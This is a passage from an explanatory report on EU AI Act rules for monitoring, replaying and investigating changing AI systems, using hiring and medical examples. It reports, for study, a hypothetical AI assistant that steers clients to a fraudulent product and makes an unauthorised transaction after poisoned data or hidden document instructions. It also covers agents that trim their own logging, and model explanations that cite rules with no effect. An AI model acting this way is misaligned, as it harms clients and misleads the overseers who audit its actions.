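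The Act does not clearly oblige an employer to share job-performance ratings of the people it hires with the provider. Without those ratings, the provider can't tell whether the tool's high scores were right, so the contract should cover sharing them.

### A voluntary template for the monitoring plan

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of the plan's contents by 2 February 2026. The Commission later proposed dropping the prescribed plan to give providers more flexibility. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, instead requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which appears to repeat a Commission text, describes the template as voluntary.

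A provider must therefore have a monitoring plan but can design its own. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers of hiring tools will have three months to use the template before the high-risk duties begin. Makers of medical devices may build the AI Act's elements into their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent.

Article 72 seems to apply from the later dates, December 2027 and August 2028, though there is some doubt. The amendment postponed parts of Chapter III, including Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, there is arguably no high-risk system for Article 72 to cover. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* instead gives 2 August 2026 for products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The earlier date has some support, because Article 72 is in Chapter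 IX and the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III.

### Three causes of a fall in accuracy

A monitoring report might show that the screening tool's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 90%. The drop has three possible causes, which require different responses.

The incoming data may have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose the tool is right about 93% of applicants under 50 and 87% of older ones. If the share of older applicants rises from 15% to 30% after a local factory closes, overall accuracy falls from 92.1% to 91.2%, even though the tool's accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

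The relation between inputs and correct answers may also have changed, which is called concept drift. If a retailer replaces most of its tills with self-service machines, years of experience as a cashier no longer predict good performance in the job. The correct scores for CVs are then different, even though the CVs look the same as before.

Finally, the system's own learning may be responsible, because a retrained tool may misjudge a CV that it used to judge correctly.

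If the company has kept the baseline model and its original test set, it can separate the effect of learning from the other two. It runs both the baseline model and the current one on the original test set and on recent applications whose correct answers it knows. The results might look like this:

| Model | Original test set | Recent applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline model | 92% | 88% |
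| Current model | 91% | 90% |

The baseline model has not changed, so its 4-point fall must come from a change in the applications or in what counts as a correct answer. Retraining has lowered the tool's score by 1 point on the old test set but raised it by 2 points on recent applications. An engineer who saw only the fall from 92% to 90% might blame retraining, when retraining had recovered half of the loss.

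To separate the first two causes, the company can check the baseline model's accuracy for each type of applicant. If accuracy is stable within each type, the mix of applicants has changed. If the model now misjudges former cashiers more often, the relation between experience and performance has probably changed. The company can detect a change in the mix as soon as applications arrive, but it has to learn how the applicants performed before it can detect a change in that relation.

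### How a tool shapes its own training data

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence "input for future operations". The Act calls this a feedback loop. The paragraph may not cover monthly retraining by engineers, but that retraining carries the same risk.

Rejected applicants never produce a job-performance record. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them have a gap in their work history. Half of each group would do the job well. The tool shortlists 30% of the applicants without a gap but only 5% of those with one, and the employer hires one in five shortlisted applicants.

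| | No gap | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Shortlisted | 240 | 10 |
| Hired | 48 | 2 |

If the next version learns from job performance, it has only two records of people with a gap. If the tool chose within that group no better than chance, there is a one-in-four probability that both did badly, which would seem to confirm the tool's low rating of the whole group. About 95 of the 190 rejected applicants with a gap would have done well, but there is no record of this.

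Training on hiring decisions is worse. The employer hired 6% of applicants without a gap and 1% of those with one, a difference the original tool created. The next version would learn from these decisions that applicants with a gap are six times less likely to be suitable.

Medical software can distort the data it learns from. If a sepsis warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early and sepsis never develops, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model that learned from such records would gradually stop giving its most useful warnings.

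The company could ask the employer to interview a random 2% of the applicants the tool rejects. In the example, that means 15 extra interviews, about four of them with people who have a gap. If one interview in five leads to a hire, collecting enough job-performance records this way would take a long time, so the interviewers should also rate each person without seeing the tool's score. The log should mark these applicants as a random sample, since an auditor could otherwise mistake them for errors or human overrides.

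### Automatic release decisions in the AEGIS study

Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS, the software that monitored their retrained sepsis model, to make release decisions by fixed rules. It checks each new version against four rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. **Reject** if sensitivity is below 0.65 or the version falls below another safety floor.
2. **Clinical review** if sensitivity is only just above the floor, or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
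3. **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or a check on matters such as fairness fails. The drift score is the share of monitored inputs, such as vital signs, whose distribution has changed significantly.
4. **Approve** if the version passes every check.

Separately, AEGIS raises an alarm about the version in service if that version performs badly on the newest patients or if the drift score is above 0.90. A new version can therefore be fit for release while the old one is triggering an alarm.

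The sepsis data came from a public research competition and included 20,336 patients from the main hospital. AEGIS approved the first six versions. The team then chose or altered the data to trigger each rule.

| Version | Data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7th | Patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 8th | Clean new batch, but contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
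| 9th | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
| 10th | Clean new batch | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 11th | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

The decisions matched the team's design, but some are debatable. AEGIS approved the ninth version without review even though it had lower sensitivity than the eighth. The paper indicates that an alarm takes precedence over the comparison with the first version, and argues that risk in the field strengthens the case for a replacement. That makes sense only if the replacement performs better on the unusual patients who set off the alarm.

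The tenth version passed every check even though its false-alarm rate was 14.4%, more than twice the first version's 6.7%. The rules compared each new version's sensitivity with the first version's but only required specificity to stay above a low minimum.

Rejecting the eleventh version did not remove its data from the training set either, because in this experiment AEGIS added every batch whatever its decision on the model. Corrupted records then made up just over half of the 48,994 records in the set, and a twelfth version would have learned from them too. A company that copied this design would need to decide separately whether to keep each batch, and log that decision.

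The team also tested the drift score on unaltered data from the two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the score always reached the 0.30 threshold when the batch came from the other hospital, and never gave a false alarm. With batches of 100, it never reached the threshold. A hospital with 50 suitable patients a month would need ten months to fill a batch of 500.

In a second experiment, AEGIS governed a model that outlines brain tumours on scans from a collection of 2,601 patients. The score was the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. AEGIS rejected the last five of twelve retrained versions because they scored between 0.698 and 0.723 on the fixed test set, below the last approved version's 0.742. If the rule had allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five.

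Four of the rejected versions scored at least 0.900 on the newest scans, while the last approved version had scored 0.892 on the batch available at the time. The batches contained different patients, so the rejected versions may not have been better, but the scores raise the possibility that the fixed test set no longer resembled the incoming patients.

Afdideh and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. They used past data and did not measure the storage or staff time required. The drift score detects changes in single inputs but not changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers. AEGIS also requires reliable expert labels for each new batch, which take time to produce.

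### Serious incidents and slow decline

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

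The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which could include a discriminatory hiring tool used in several member states. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first.

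For the screening tool, the most likely trigger is discrimination. A fall in the share of older applicants on the shortlist from 24% to 17% is a warning sign, but whether there has been a breach is a legal judgement. The company should record when each monitoring result reached a responsible person, because the deadline depends on when the company became aware.

The AI Act required guidance on these reports by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September, but no final version appears to be available. For medical devices, the Act limits reports to breaches of fundamental-rights rules, and makers report deaths and injuries under device law.

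Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. Suppose a hospital has 300 patients with a brain bleed each year, and the software's sensitivity falls from 92% to 88%, so that it misses 36 bleeds a year instead of 24. The hospital might report a miss that killed a patient, but each miss looks like those the software was always expected to make, and one extra a month is hard to notice. The decline becomes visible only when someone counts all the bleeds, including those the software found.

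An earlier review by Babic and others, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found this gap in the FDA's adverse-event database. The review covered 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device. Drift does not count as an adverse event, so makers have nothing to report until it contributes to one. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes somewhat further by requiring makers to report certain statistically significant increases in less serious incidents, but someone first has to record each missed bleed as an incident.

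In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect drift. Neither that request nor the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI requires anyone to report a gradual decline in performance.

### When the answers arrive 90 days late

Suppose the screening company learns whether a high score was right only when the employer rates the new hire, 90 days after the tool scored the CV. The company also releases a new version of the tool on the first of each month.

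| Version | In service | Ratings arrive | Newer versions by the last rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028.01 | 1–31 January | 31 March – 30 April | February, March, April |
| 2028.02 | 1–29 February | 1–29 May | March, April, May |
| 2028.03 | 1–31 March | 30 May – 29 June | April, May, June |

By the time the company has the full results for the January version, it has released three newer ones. If the January version wrongly rejects one extra applicant in a hundred and the later versions share the fault, an employer with 5,000 applications a month will have wrongly rejected about 200 more people by the end of April. The employer can't see those errors directly in the ratings, which cover only the people it hired.

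The number of newer versions is roughly the delay divided by the time between updates. After a 90-day delay, a tool updated every night would have 90 newer versions, while one updated every quarter would have only one.

The delay also affects training. If the company trains on these ratings, the May version is the first that can learn from all of January's hires. The last January ratings arrive on 30 April, so the company would have one day to find any faults in them before the May version went into service. Holding each month's ratings back for one more cycle to check them would be safer, but the tool would then learn from even older decisions.

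If each rating isn't recorded with the version that scored the applicant, a report on the ratings received in April would seem to describe the April version, even though nearly all of them concern the January version.

Changes in the incoming CVs, the share of each group on the shortlist and the rate of human overrides are available much sooner, within days. Afdideh and colleagues also suggest running earlier versions in the background and comparing their outputs with the current version's. They propose this mainly to detect deliberately corrupted training data and have not tested it. A sudden rise in disagreement would show that something had changed, but not which version was right.

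Gilbert and colleagues go further and suggest randomly assigning users to different versions of the system, as website developers do, and comparing the results. This would separate the effect of an update from that of a change in the users. They stress that the developer must first assess the risks and whether ethical approval is needed. A hiring tool would also have to comply with the AI Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions.

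### Continue, freeze, restore or withdraw

If monitoring gives a provider reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. In practice, the screening company has four main options.

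| Response | When it fits | Record it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The change is within the limits and may be chance. | The figures, the reason for continuing, who decided and the date of the next check |
| Freeze | Recent learning is suspect, but the current version is still acceptable. | The version, the time of the freeze, what it covers and the data held back from training |
| Restore an earlier version | An earlier version is safer or more accurate for current applicants. | The archived system state, a new test on recent applications and a list of the decisions to review |
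| Withdraw, disable or recall | No available version is acceptable. | The reason, the deployers informed, the time each stopped using the tool and the decisions to review |

A decision to continue should rest on a comparison with the assessed baseline, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

A freeze has to cover the reference store as well as the parameters. A frozen tool gradually becomes outdated, so the company should set a date to review the freeze.

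Freezing the system after a serious incident can protect evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The wording covers alterations made during an investigation and does not expressly mention routine learning. But an overnight update could destroy the same evidence, so the company should stop automatic learning and copy the system state as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

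Restoring an earlier version may not fix a bad update, because the earlier version may no longer fit current data. In the comparison above, the baseline model is correct on about 88% of recent applications and the current one on about 90%. Going back to the baseline would make the tool less accurate, even though the baseline scored better in its original test. It could still be the right choice if the current version discriminated against a group and the baseline did not. The company would have to test both on recent applications to find out.

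Restoring only part of the system also creates a risk. If the company reinstalls the March parameters but keeps the June reference store and instructions, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. The fault is also likely to return if the restored model learns from the same faulty data, so the company has to mark the suspect data and keep them out of training until it has checked them.

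The last row of the table groups measures that the Act treats separately. Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system but does not stop existing customers from using it. A recall returns the system to the provider, takes it out of service or disables its use. If the fault affects current applicants, the screening company needs to disable or recall the tool as well as stop selling it. Employers will then need another way to handle applications, and the company should tell them which earlier scores to review.

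## Reconstructing a past decision after the system has changed

To review an earlier score, someone has to find out how the tool produced it, and the version that did so is often no longer in use. The screening company may do this on its own initiative. Applicants, authorities and injured people can also demand answers, but the law entitles each group to different evidence.

### Who can ask, and for what

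*Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, gives the applicant who scored 41 on 14 March 2028 the right to obtain from the employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the employer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

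As Mahale points out, neither part of this right covers how the system produced its output. The employer could arguably satisfy it by telling her that the tool gave her CV 41 points, that the cut-off was 67 and that no recruiter read the CV. Even this answer depends on the March log entry. If the employer ran her CV again in September and reported a score of 63, it would be describing a different system. The screening company has the model but has no duty to her under Article 86, so the employer's contract should require the company to help.

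Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. The GDPR provides a comparable right for decisions that software makes alone, so Article 86 may have limited practical effect, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Article 86 probably adds most where a recruiter makes the final decision based on the tool's ranking. Austria's social affairs ministry notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

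An authority can ask for much more. *Article 21*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, requires a provider to answer a reasoned request with the documents that demonstrate compliance, and to give access to the logs it controls. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's edition, gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have not been enough.

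Neither article mentions parameters or earlier versions. An authority could argue that a stored March model is part of the documentation or the source code, but the provider could dispute either claim.

The official text of the European Union's 2026 amendment adds two useful powers. A body that enforces anti-discrimination law can obtain records through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or employer if necessary. The AI Office can order companies to keep data and documents, which could stop automatic deletion during an inquiry. That power covers only the systems the AI Office supervises, such as those developed by the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on.

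*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must still inform the authorities before altering the system, a rule the Commission's draft guidance repeats, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The article does not specify which records the investigation should use. Replaying decisions on a separate copy leaves the running system untouched, so the provider can start at once.

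### Claims for injury

A patient whose brain bleed the software missed may want compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects. It covers products released after 8 December 2026. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats, was "after 9 December 2026", which left products released on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

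The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover the loss of a job opportunity alone, so the rejected applicant would normally have to rely on other law, such as equality law.

When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. If the manufacturer kept control after release, the court also considers when that control ended. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. The brain-scan company therefore can't escape liability for a faulty July update by proving that the January version was safe. The same probably holds for changes the software learned from a hospital's own scans, if the company authorised that learning.

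A better version does not by itself make the older one defective. If the September software finds a bleed that the March software missed, the patient still has to show that the March software was less safe than people were entitled to expect or the law required. The March version and its test results are therefore important evidence for both sides.

Once a claimant in court has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file of 100 million parameters might not be enough. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

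- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk in question;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

One example of such a breach, according to a recital, is failing to equip a product with the logging functions that the law requires. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

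The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the March model before anyone complained. A deleted model is no longer "at the defendant's disposal", so the company could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. On that reading, a company that deletes early is better off than one that keeps the model and refuses to produce it. A further presumption reduces this advantage. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the injury, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The company would then have to rebut the presumption without the deleted model, which might have cleared the company.

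### Explanations before logs

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same date for Articles 73 and 74. For Annex III systems, the logging duty and the authorities' access to logs under Article 21 both begin only on 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of a decision that the Act does not require anyone to log.

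The amendment does not settle how strong the right is during this period. The postponement of Article 6 creates the same doubt here as for the monitoring duty, because an employer could argue that no system is high-risk yet and that Article 86 therefore covers nothing. However, Article 86 identifies its systems by reference to Annex III, and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it does not address.

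For some tools the gap could last much longer. Under the concession for systems released before the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to their "operators", a term that includes employers, only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this removes the right to an explanation as well as the logging duty.

### Replaying the March decision

If the company has archived the whole system state, an engineer can reconstruct the applicant's score in five steps:

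1. Identify the version. The log entry for CV 88213 names version 2028.03. The engineer checks the update, rollback and trial entries from that week for anything that contradicts it.
2. Restore that version on a separate computer, with the settings, instructions and reference data of 14 March, and compare its fingerprints with those in the log. The engineer also disables any function that acts on the outside world, such as sending rejection emails.
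3. Replay the CV exactly as the applicant submitted it.
4. Compare the result with the log. If the replay gives 47 instead of 41, some part of the state is probably missing or wrong, and the engineer should find it before going further.
5. Vary one element, keep everything else the same and score the CV again.

Steps 1 to 4 show what happened: this version gave this CV this score. Evidence of why it did so comes from step 5.

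A language model may need many replays. Mahale cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at the setting meant to remove randomness and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, or word fragments, and then diverged. Changes in server load caused the differences, which disappeared with software whose results do not depend on load. An engineer should first measure how much the results vary when nothing has been altered. If unaltered replays differ by 3 points, a 2-point difference after an alteration is not evidence that the alteration had an effect.

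Suppose the engineer fills the applicant's two-year gap with two more years in her last job, which also gives her more experience, and her score rises from 41 to 58. If the engineer instead moves the dates to close the gap but keeps her total experience the same, her score is 55. The gap itself therefore lowered her score by about 14 points. Without it she would still have missed the cut-off of 67, so the gap alone did not cause the rejection.

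Testing one element at a time can also mislead. By September the company had retrained the model, and the employer had lowered the cut-off from 67 to 60. The same CV would now reach the shortlist:

| Model | Cut-off 67 | Cut-off 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March model, score 41 | Rejected | Rejected |
| September model, score 63 | Rejected | Shortlisted |

An investigator who started with the March system and changed only the model or only the cut-off would still get a rejection, and would conclude that neither change made a difference. Reversing either change in the September system also leads to a rejection, which makes each change seem decisive. When several things have changed, the investigator needs to test combinations of changes as well as each one alone.

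Even an exact replay does not show that a decision was right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* separates replaying a decision from judging whether the process behind it was appropriate. In its example, a fraud detector with out-of-date data gives a payment a risk score of 0.62 instead of the 0.85 that correct data would have produced. Replaying the decision with the recorded data would return 0.62 again.

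### Finding the step that decided the outcome

An agent is harder to investigate because a change to one step can alter every step after it. The simulated chain in Mahale's September 2026 paper, which showed why an agent's log should include random numbers, is simple enough to work through by hand. Each of its four steps produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 1 is a coin toss that has no influence on the outcome.
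- Step 2 is a search whose result is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- Step 3 is another coin toss without influence.
- Step 4 is an action that follows the search result 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is half the search result plus half the action. In the run under investigation, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

To measure a step's effect, the investigator resamples its result many times, averages the outcomes and subtracts the original outcome of 1. The measured effect depends on how the investigator treats the later steps.

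| Step | Later steps use new random numbers | Later steps reuse the original random numbers | Later steps keep their original results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Decisive search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, step 1 and the search both lower the average outcome to 0.5. Mahale proves that these effects are equal in every run of the chain, so more repetitions would not separate them, but reusing the original random numbers does.

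The last column shows how much of the search's effect is direct. If the action stays at 1, redrawing the search lowers the average outcome to 0.75. The other half of the effect comes from the search changing the action.

Reusing the random numbers hides the search's effect in one run in ten, when the action is the opposite of the search result. A search result of 1 then leads to an action of 0, and a result of 0 leads to an action of 1, so the outcome is 0.5 either way. This exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and it never occurred with the five other weights Mahale tried.

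Rerunning a step also can't show how much it influenced a decision if the step always gives the same result. The screening tool's ranking model may score the same CV 41 every time, however much that score matters to the decision. To measure the model's influence, an investigator has to change its input or the model itself.

Two sound methods can also identify different steps as the cause of a decision. Mahale compared this approach with an earlier one by Jaineet Shah, which identifies the last step that still makes a measurable difference. Shah's method picked out the action in all 60 runs, but in 52 of them the search had the largest effect when random numbers were reused. The results differ because Shah's method finds the step at which the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's finds the step whose own result made the difference. A provider that reports "the cause" of a decision should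 say which of these it means.

Mahale then lists twelve things a provider would need to record or do, in three levels:

- To reconstruct the sequence, the record needs an identifier for the whole run, the order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the final decision.
- To replay a step, it also needs the source of every random number, the probabilities from which each model chose, the software and hardware, the outside data each tool read, and a statement of which tools are safe to run again.
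- To support a challenge, companies need to keep the record as long as the technical documentation and agree on a common identifier or make one company responsible for the whole record. They also need to report when a calculation of effects was not possible.

Recording the source of the random numbers takes almost no resources if the provider plans for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. Recording the probabilities takes the most resources. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale did not examine whether data protection law would allow keeping records for so long.

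Whether existing logs identify the steps that matter to a decision also remains an open question. The paper specifies an experiment that would rank the steps of each decision in a live, regulated agent system by their measured effect, then compare that ranking with the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as those that took longest or produced the most text. Mahale predicts a weak match but did not run the experiment, because no suitable live system was available.

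### Evidence in several companies' hands

A single company might not have all the records on Mahale's list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial adviser whose AI assistant is built on another company's model. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the reference store, hidden instructions in a document, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

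The advisory firm has the logs, instructions and reference store, so it can look for corrupted entries and replay the parts it controls. The model's supplier can check whether the training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator may see only the inputs and outputs, and an unannounced model update could prevent it from reproducing those outputs. Each could investigate competently and still miss a cause that can be found only in another party's records.

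*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* notes that in agent systems, each agent may keep its own log in its own format, with no common identifier for the decision. The instructions that explain why an agent acted often disappear when the task ends. The paper proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits it checked, the work it passed on and its result, with identifiers that link these records.

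Suppose the screening company adds an agent that asks one service to verify a diploma and another to summarise the CV. The company could create a case number for each application and send it with both requests. If the diploma service wrongly reports that a qualification does not exist, an investigator can use the case number to find that answer in the service's log and check whether it reached the summary.

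The case number helps only if the other companies record it and keep their logs. An outside supplier may also refuse to reveal how its model reached an answer. The model's own explanation does not solve this, because it may include a rule that had no effect on the result. If ordinary software records that the agent checked a limit, that record is better evidence than the model's explanation.

### When the old version is gone

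If the company has deleted the March model, it can't replay the decision. It may still be able to answer part of the applicant's question from the remaining evidence.

| Remaining evidence | What it can show | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her log entry | The version, the score and the cut-off | Why the score was 41 |
| Other applicants' scores from the March version | Whether people with gaps tended to score lower | Whether the gap lowered her score |
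| The February and April models | Whether the versions before and after penalise her gap | Whether the March version did too |
| The March training data and code | How newly trained copies treat her CV | Whether the original treated it the same way |
| Only the September model | How the tool treats her CV now | How the March version treated it |

Applicants with gaps in their work history may score lower because they have less experience, so an investigator should compare the scores of applicants with similar experience and qualifications. The comparison would still show only a pattern across a group, though that may be what a discrimination case needs.

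Training new copies of the March model can help an investigator estimate how it treated her CV. Suppose an engineer trains 20 models on the March data with different random numbers, and all 20 take between 9 and 18 points off her CV for the gap. The March model probably did something similar, although it could have been an exception. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that findings from substitute models carry less weight as evidence, and that researchers still lack a good way to state how uncertain those findings are.

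Nobody can recover the score the March model would have given her CV without the gap, or check by replay whether the version named in the log produced the 41. The employer can still use the log entry to explain the tool's role in her rejection, but cannot tell her for certain whether the gap counted against her.

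## Recording changes in how a system interprets its instructions

Suppose the applicant has a two-year gap in her work history because she was caring for her father. Whether the gap counts against her depends on how the system interprets "relevant experience", and that interpretation can change even if nobody edits the model or its instructions.

A change of interpretation is a change in how a system applies the same rule or instruction to the same case. Retraining or a new underlying model can cause one, but it is hardest to spot when neither has happened. Suppose the screening company also sells a recruiting assistant that is built on a language model and instructed to prefer applicants with relevant experience. One customer runs care homes and hires both care assistants and bookkeepers. In January 2028 the assistant ignores unpaid care work. Recruiters sometimes overrule it and explain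 why. It stores their corrections in its memory and uses them when assessing later CVs. By June it counts two years of caring for a parent as two years of experience. The parameters, the instruction and the stated purpose have not changed since January.

*Hierarchical Long-Term Semantic Memory for LinkedIn's Hiring Agent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system of this kind that LinkedIn has fully deployed in its Hiring Assistant. SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks* quotes LinkedIn as saying that recruiters' feedback helps the assistant "continuously learn each recruiter's preferences".

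### Why this is not simply lower accuracy or a new purpose

Measuring accuracy requires agreed answers, and here the right answers are in dispute. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 200 CVs in January and again in June, and six applicants with care experience move from rejection to the shortlist. Two groups of experts label the same CVs and disagree only about these six.

| Who labels the CVs | January assistant | June assistant |
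| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts who exclude care work | 184 correct (92%) | 178 correct (89%) |
| Experts who include care work | 178 correct (89%) | 184 correct (92%) |

The first group would report a decline of three points and the second an improvement of three points.

The purpose has not changed either, because the assistant still ranks applicants for the same employer's vacancies. It would change if the employer started using the assistant to choose staff for promotion.

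*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory. The term is accurate only if the earlier behaviour was closer to the instructions. In the care-work case, the assistant may be following the instruction better in June than it did in January, at least for care assistants.

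### Experiments on agents with memory

Experiments show that stored text alone can change a language model's decisions. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined six models with three memory systems and gave each combination 100 ordinary tasks. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the tasks to include prejudiced remarks, such as a user blaming a setback on some group. After every 20 tasks, they ran the same test of 3,776 decisions, such as predicting the salaries of people who differed only in race or gender. During the test, the models could read their memory but not add to it.

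The team measured how far the average scores of different groups spread apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 30% of tasks rewritten, the spread for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 1.72 to 5.65 points over 80 tasks, depending on the memory system. With two groups, the measure is half the gap between their averages, so a rise of 5.65 would widen that gap by about 11 points. The increase for Claude Haiku 3 was 0.23 to 2.43 points. In about 70% of the combinations tested, prejudice about one characteristic also increased bias on a different one.

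A general instruction to stay neutral helped only a little. Having a separate model label biased memories before the main model used them cut the growth in bias by 43% to 55%. The remarks were artificial and frequent, so the figures do not show how fast a real recruiter's comments would affect an assistant.

Memories can also affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks in 105 scenarios, along with notes about the user's private life. In one scenario, an agent chose a quick data check over a thorough one because the notes said the user skimmed novels. Notes that reflected a trait such as impatience shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers had refined the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these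 figures are worst cases.

The effect persisted when common memory software selected what to store. The software often dropped the context and saved a private preference as a general rule. The care-home employer could have the same problem if recruiters made their corrections while hiring care assistants and the AI assistant then applied them to bookkeepers. Some of the scenarios also tested whether a user's preference for simplicity would lead an agent to reduce its logging, which would remove evidence of the change.

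*Procedure Inference as Memory* (Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the recruiting case. The LinkedIn team simulated 30 recruiters with five hiring projects each over 14 daily sessions. Each recruiter had hidden priorities, such as being strict about skills but flexible about location, and relaxed one of them after candidates turned down an approach. The assistant had to infer these priorities from the recruiters' behaviour. In one version, a language model wrote general "procedures" for interpreting recruiters' decisions, without any change to its parameters.

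These written procedures reduced the length of conversations by 34% to 39% compared with an assistant without memory. But the assistant using them recognised flexible requirements somewhat less well than one that only looked up linked past events. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms, was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for the other assistant.

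On the fifteenth day, the team asked each version of the assistant which requirement a recruiter had relaxed. In 10 of the 20 cases, the evidence was too weak to tell, so the correct response was to give no answer.

| What the assistant used | Correct requirement (of 10) | Correctly gave no answer (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full conversation history | 2 | 1 |
| Linked past events | 6 | 3 |
| Linked events and written procedures | 3 | 8 |
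| Linked events and procedures from a specially trained model | 6 | 6 |

The best version was right in only 12 of 20 cases. The samples were small, each version was tested on different cases, and AI reviewers set the reference answers. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can easily infer a preference its recruiter never had.

Such a mistake can last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may carry an inference about a person into every later interaction, until the inference is treated as an established fact, even though no record contained it and correction requests don't reach it. If several recruiters share a memory, the mistake can also affect people who had no part in it. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies how errors spread this way by storing a biased evaluator's scores in a memory that a second agent then uses.

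### The care-work case under the AI Act

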